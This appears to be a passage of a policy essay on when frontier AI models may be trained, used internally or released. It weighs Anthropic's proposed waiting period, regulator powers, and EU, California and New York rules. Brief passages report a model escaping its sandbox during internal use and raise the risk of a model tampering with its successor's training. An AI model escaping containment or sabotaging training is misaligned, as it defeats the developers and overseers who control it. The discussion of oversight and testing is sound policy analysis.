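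For 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic won't use that model for research aimed at making future models more capable. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the company may lengthen the period over time. Amodei presents the policy as an experiment, not a permanent commitment.

On 30 November he also announced three delays, which affect different people:

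- Anthropic moved the start of pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next model from November to January. It will wait longer if its security and alignment work isn't going well enough.
- It postponed full internal deployment of a frontier model, so its own staff have to wait.
- It paused the general release of new frontier models until its classifiers, the filters that recognise misuse, get better.

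Amodei said no safety or security incident had caused the delay in training. The delay helped Anthropic move staff to security and monitoring, and find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

The pause in releases comes closest to a release criterion because it depends on a specific improvement, but "better classifiers" is not a measurable standard. A testable standard would specify what share of serious misuse attempts the classifiers have to catch and who makes the attempts. Tech Trenches makes a similar complaint about the training delay, since Anthropic alone decides when its work is good enough and outsiders never saw the original date. The blog also points out that Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, three weeks before the announcement, and disclosed the training delay to investors in October.

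The prospectus makes it more likely that Anthropic moved the date, because a false statement there would carry legal risk. The commercial cost is harder to judge. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Amodei called the launch delays "costly", but WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that the shares closed 15.9% higher on the day. An index provider was adding the stock that day, which forced some funds to buy it, so the rise may have had little to do with the essay.

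### What people could learn during the wait

Fourteen days include ten working days, half the time the EU's Code of Practice describes as appropriate for most outside tests. Sixty days would just cover the eight weeks of elicitation at the hypothetical company described earlier, if its team started on the first day. Ninety days would be longer than METR's 11-week study at Anthropic.

Staff could also first use the model only for work other than capability research and monitor what it does. This waiting period would give them time to find faults that earlier tests had missed before the model works on its successor's training code. OpenAI found such a fault when its long-running model escaped its sandbox during limited internal use. Testers could study how the model behaves in AI research by having it repeat old projects in a sealed environment, with deliberate opportunities to tamper with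 the results.

The proposal doesn't require anyone to do these things. Unless an agency extends the wait, even an untested model can start work on its successor when the period ends. Legislators could require the developer to submit test results and an argument for going ahead before then.

A wait also slows research by less than its own length, because the older models keep working. Suppose the new model would build its successor *s* times as fast as the old one. During a wait of *w* weeks, the old model does work that the new one would have done in *w*/*s* weeks, so the successor arrives later by

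*w* − *w*/*s* = *w*(1 − 1/*s*).

Here is how long the successor would take in an invented case in which the old model would need 24 weeks:

| Speed of the new model | No wait | 2-week wait | 12-week wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twice the old model's | 12 weeks | 13 weeks | 18 weeks |
| Six times the old model's | 4 weeks | 5.7 weeks | 14 weeks |

A long wait is like a control rod because it slows progress very little when a new model is only slightly better, but removes most of the acceleration when each model greatly speeds up the next. A two-week wait would have little effect in either case. The calculation ignores time spent waiting for scarce computers, and including it would make all the differences smaller.

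If a law defined "significantly more capable" as at least 10% better on some index, a company could train five models in a row, each 9% better than the last, and end up 54% ahead without ever waiting. To prevent this, the law would have to compare each model with the last one that had completed a wait. Companies could also abuse the exemption for safety work, because a better automatic grader can both catch misbehaviour and help train a more capable model. Tech Trenches notes that Anthropic itself decides which of its work counts as safety and which as capability. An outsider with access to the project logs could check some of these decisions.

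### Rivals that don't wait

If only one developer waits, others may build the next dangerous model first. After Amodei's announcement, critics quoted in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) contrasted Anthropic with Google, which had released four Gemini 4 models since mid-October. In September, Google's Logan Kilpatrick had said the company was seeing early signs of recursive self-improvement.

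A federal law would solve this problem among American companies but not with China. President Trump has warned that strict rules could slow the United States down and has argued for lighter ones because China might catch up, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). Amodei estimates that American developers are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones.

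In the hypothetical case, a 12-week wait shortens the lead over Chinese developers by six weeks per generation if each model doubles the speed of research. If Chinese developers kept their pace and nothing else changed, a six-month lead would last about four generations and a 12-month lead between eight and nine, which is enough time to learn a lot.

Amodei wants to lengthen the American lead over China while using some of it to delay release. He would block shipments of chips and chip-making equipment to China, cut off remote access to data centres from China, and act against distillation and the theft of weights. Thezvi thinks the lead is larger than Amodei suggests, especially in the ability to push the frontier forward rather than follow it. If so, the objection that delay would let China catch up is much weaker. Theft of the weights would strengthen that objection, because China would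 get the new model while its developer was still not allowed to use it.

### The power of the regulator

Amodei wants the government to have the power to block training runs and internal use of models, as well as releases. He also wants capability thresholds beyond which a model could not go ahead without corresponding improvements in safety and security. An agency such as CAISI would set the thresholds, and Diario TI notes that the essay proposes no values for them.

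Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objects that the plan depends on a regulator nobody has made trustworthy. Freedom Bunker quotes him as saying that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but never discusses how to align the officials who could shut it down. He also expects the largest companies, which can afford large legal teams, to write rules that keep newcomers out.

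Amodei proposes limiting the rules to companies at the frontier, which would protect small firms for now but not a firm about to join the leaders. Legislators could make arbitrary decisions less likely by requiring the agency to publish its reasons, decide by a deadline and defend its decision in court. They could also let the agency license several independent testers, so that a developer wouldn't depend on one tester's judgement.

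Thezvi has the opposite concern, that testing and auditing will not constrain developers. Leading developers already test their models and let outsiders test them, so a law that only required this would change little. Both critics could be right if officials were strict with newcomers and lenient with companies they had worked with for years.

### What laws and agreements require

The EU Code of Practice comes closest to requiring a safety case. Developers that sign it agree to proceed with a model only if they determine that its systemic risks are acceptable. By the time they put the model on the market, they normally have to send the EU's AI Office a report that justifies this conclusion, gives the safety margins, and describes conditions that would invalidate the justification. In most cases, outside evaluators must also have tested the model. The developer judges this evidence first and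 doesn't need the AI Office's approval to release the model, but the European Commission can later restrict the model or order its withdrawal under the AI Act.

California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and to follow it. When they release a new frontier model, they must publish a report that summarises their risk assessments and the role of outside evaluators. They must also send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. The law sets no level of risk that would prevent a release, so a company could release a model on weak evidence of safety and still comply if it described that evidence accurately.

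Thezvi points out that this kind of disclosure can lose value if a company gives the state one document and uses another to make its decisions. Anthropic wrote a compliance framework for the California law that is separate from its own policy, which makes this possible.

The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in 2025 barred a large developer from releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amended law, which takes effect in January 2027, drops this stricter test, relies mainly on disclosure, and is closer to California's law. OpenAI groups both laws with Illinois's Senate Bill 315 as sources of "common safeguards" that other states could adopt, according to *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026). OpenAI calls this reverse federalism, because Congress could later turn the states' shared rules into national law.

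By September 2026 California's legislature had also passed bills on who may check these claims. One would create a process for designating independent organisations qualified to assess AI risks, and another would set standards of independence and transparency for AI auditors. These bills could make evidence about a model more credible, though they don't define what that evidence must show.

Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* supports state disclosure laws but argues that transparency alone is no longer enough. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that in June Amodei wanted President Trump's executive order on AI to go further and require testing for risks from hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research. Amodei welcomed the White House Accord, which is also voluntary, but argues that a single company breaking its promises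 could endanger the public.

OpenAI also wants mandatory national rules, and plans to develop industry standards with other frontier developers, with or without government support. Lehane suggests starting with monitoring models for misaligned behaviour. He also wants governments to set shared safety bars for when development should slow or stop. Companies could agree on such a bar faster than Congress could, and they know what is practical, but they would also have an interest in choosing one that all of them already meet. Lehane says industry standards should complement the law, not replace it.

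The proposals ask for very different things:

| Proposal | Condition | Evidence it would accept | What it demands |
|---|---|---|---|
| **2024 red line** | No self-improvement without human approval and assistance | Capability tests, records of approvals | Evidence |
| ***Bare Minimum Mitigations*** | Four safeguards are in place | Drills with planted faults, attempted thefts, staff interviews | Evidence for three, disclosure for one |
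| ***The Checklist*** | Early models behave well and could not cause a catastrophe if they didn't | Tests of behaviour, attacks on safeguards | Evidence |
| **Numerical limit** | Estimated risk is below a fixed number | A safety case that combines every kind of evidence | Evidence |
| **2025 superintelligence statement** | Scientific consensus and public support | Nothing available now | Evidence and consent |
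| **Amodei's waiting period** | 60 to 90 days have passed | None needed unless an agency extends the wait | Time |
| **Amodei's thresholds** | Safety has improved in step with ability | Tests by an agency or licensed testers, risk assessments | Evidence |
| **EU Code of Practice** | Developer finds the risk acceptable and justifies this | Capability tests, safety margins, outside evaluation | Evidence, judged first by the developer |
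| **California and New York** | Developer publishes its framework and reports | Whatever the developer's framework calls for | Mainly disclosure |

### The case for a lower bar, or a different one

Some people who take the risks seriously still think demanding strong evidence now would be a mistake. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, argues that a mature science of AI risk could easily take decades. Strict rules based on today's understanding might be badly designed, and waiting for better understanding might mean tolerating high risk. He would have companies adopt rough safety practices early and keep revising them, much as they do with their products. On this view, critics should judge a company's framework by how often the company revises it and whether it resolves the open questions it lists, rather than by the rigour of the first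 version.

The history of capability thresholds partly supports Karnofsky. Anthropic has rewritten its AI-research threshold several times because earlier versions didn't work, and a law that had fixed the first version would now be out of date. But revision works only if a company can survive its mistakes and learn from them. That is a reasonable assumption for a paid interface, which the developer can shut down, but a poor one for published weights. Revision can also weaken a rule, as when Anthropic dropped its unconditional pledge to pause.

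In *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that whether an AI system does harm usually depends on how people use it, which the developer can't see. A model that writes a persuasive email, for example, has no information about whether it is for marketing or fraud. They think much of the current effort is misplaced and would put more of the defences where the harm would occur. One of the California bills that OpenAI supports would do this by requiring gene synthesis companies to follow federal screening standards. Screening could stop someone from ordering a dangerous virus whichever model had helped to design it, including a stolen or open one.

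This is a strong argument about misuse, so a release decision should consider how well the outside world is defended. It applies much less to a model that tampers with its successor's training, because that harm would start inside the company, where the developer is the one who could see it.

Withholding a model can also leave people less safe. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, has described a "defenders window", a limited period when the most capable AI can help people repair critical systems before attackers have equally good tools. Anthropic's 18,000 security issues illustrate the benefit, because its own models found many of them, according to Parekh. A hospital without access to such a model might leave similar flaws open for months. The argument favours early access for defenders more than general release, because a general release would give attackers the model on the same day.

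People who want a lower bar may also judge the stakes differently. The earlier limit of 0.1% on the probability of danger assumes that releasing a dangerous model would do a thousand times as much harm as the benefit lost by withholding a safe one. Someone who thinks the harm would be only ten times the benefit, because society would adapt and developers would soon withdraw the model, would accept a probability of up to about 9%. Ordinary tests and a few months of restricted use might meet that standard. More testing can't settle which limit to use, because the choice depends on how bad the worst outcome would be and how much of the harm people could undo.
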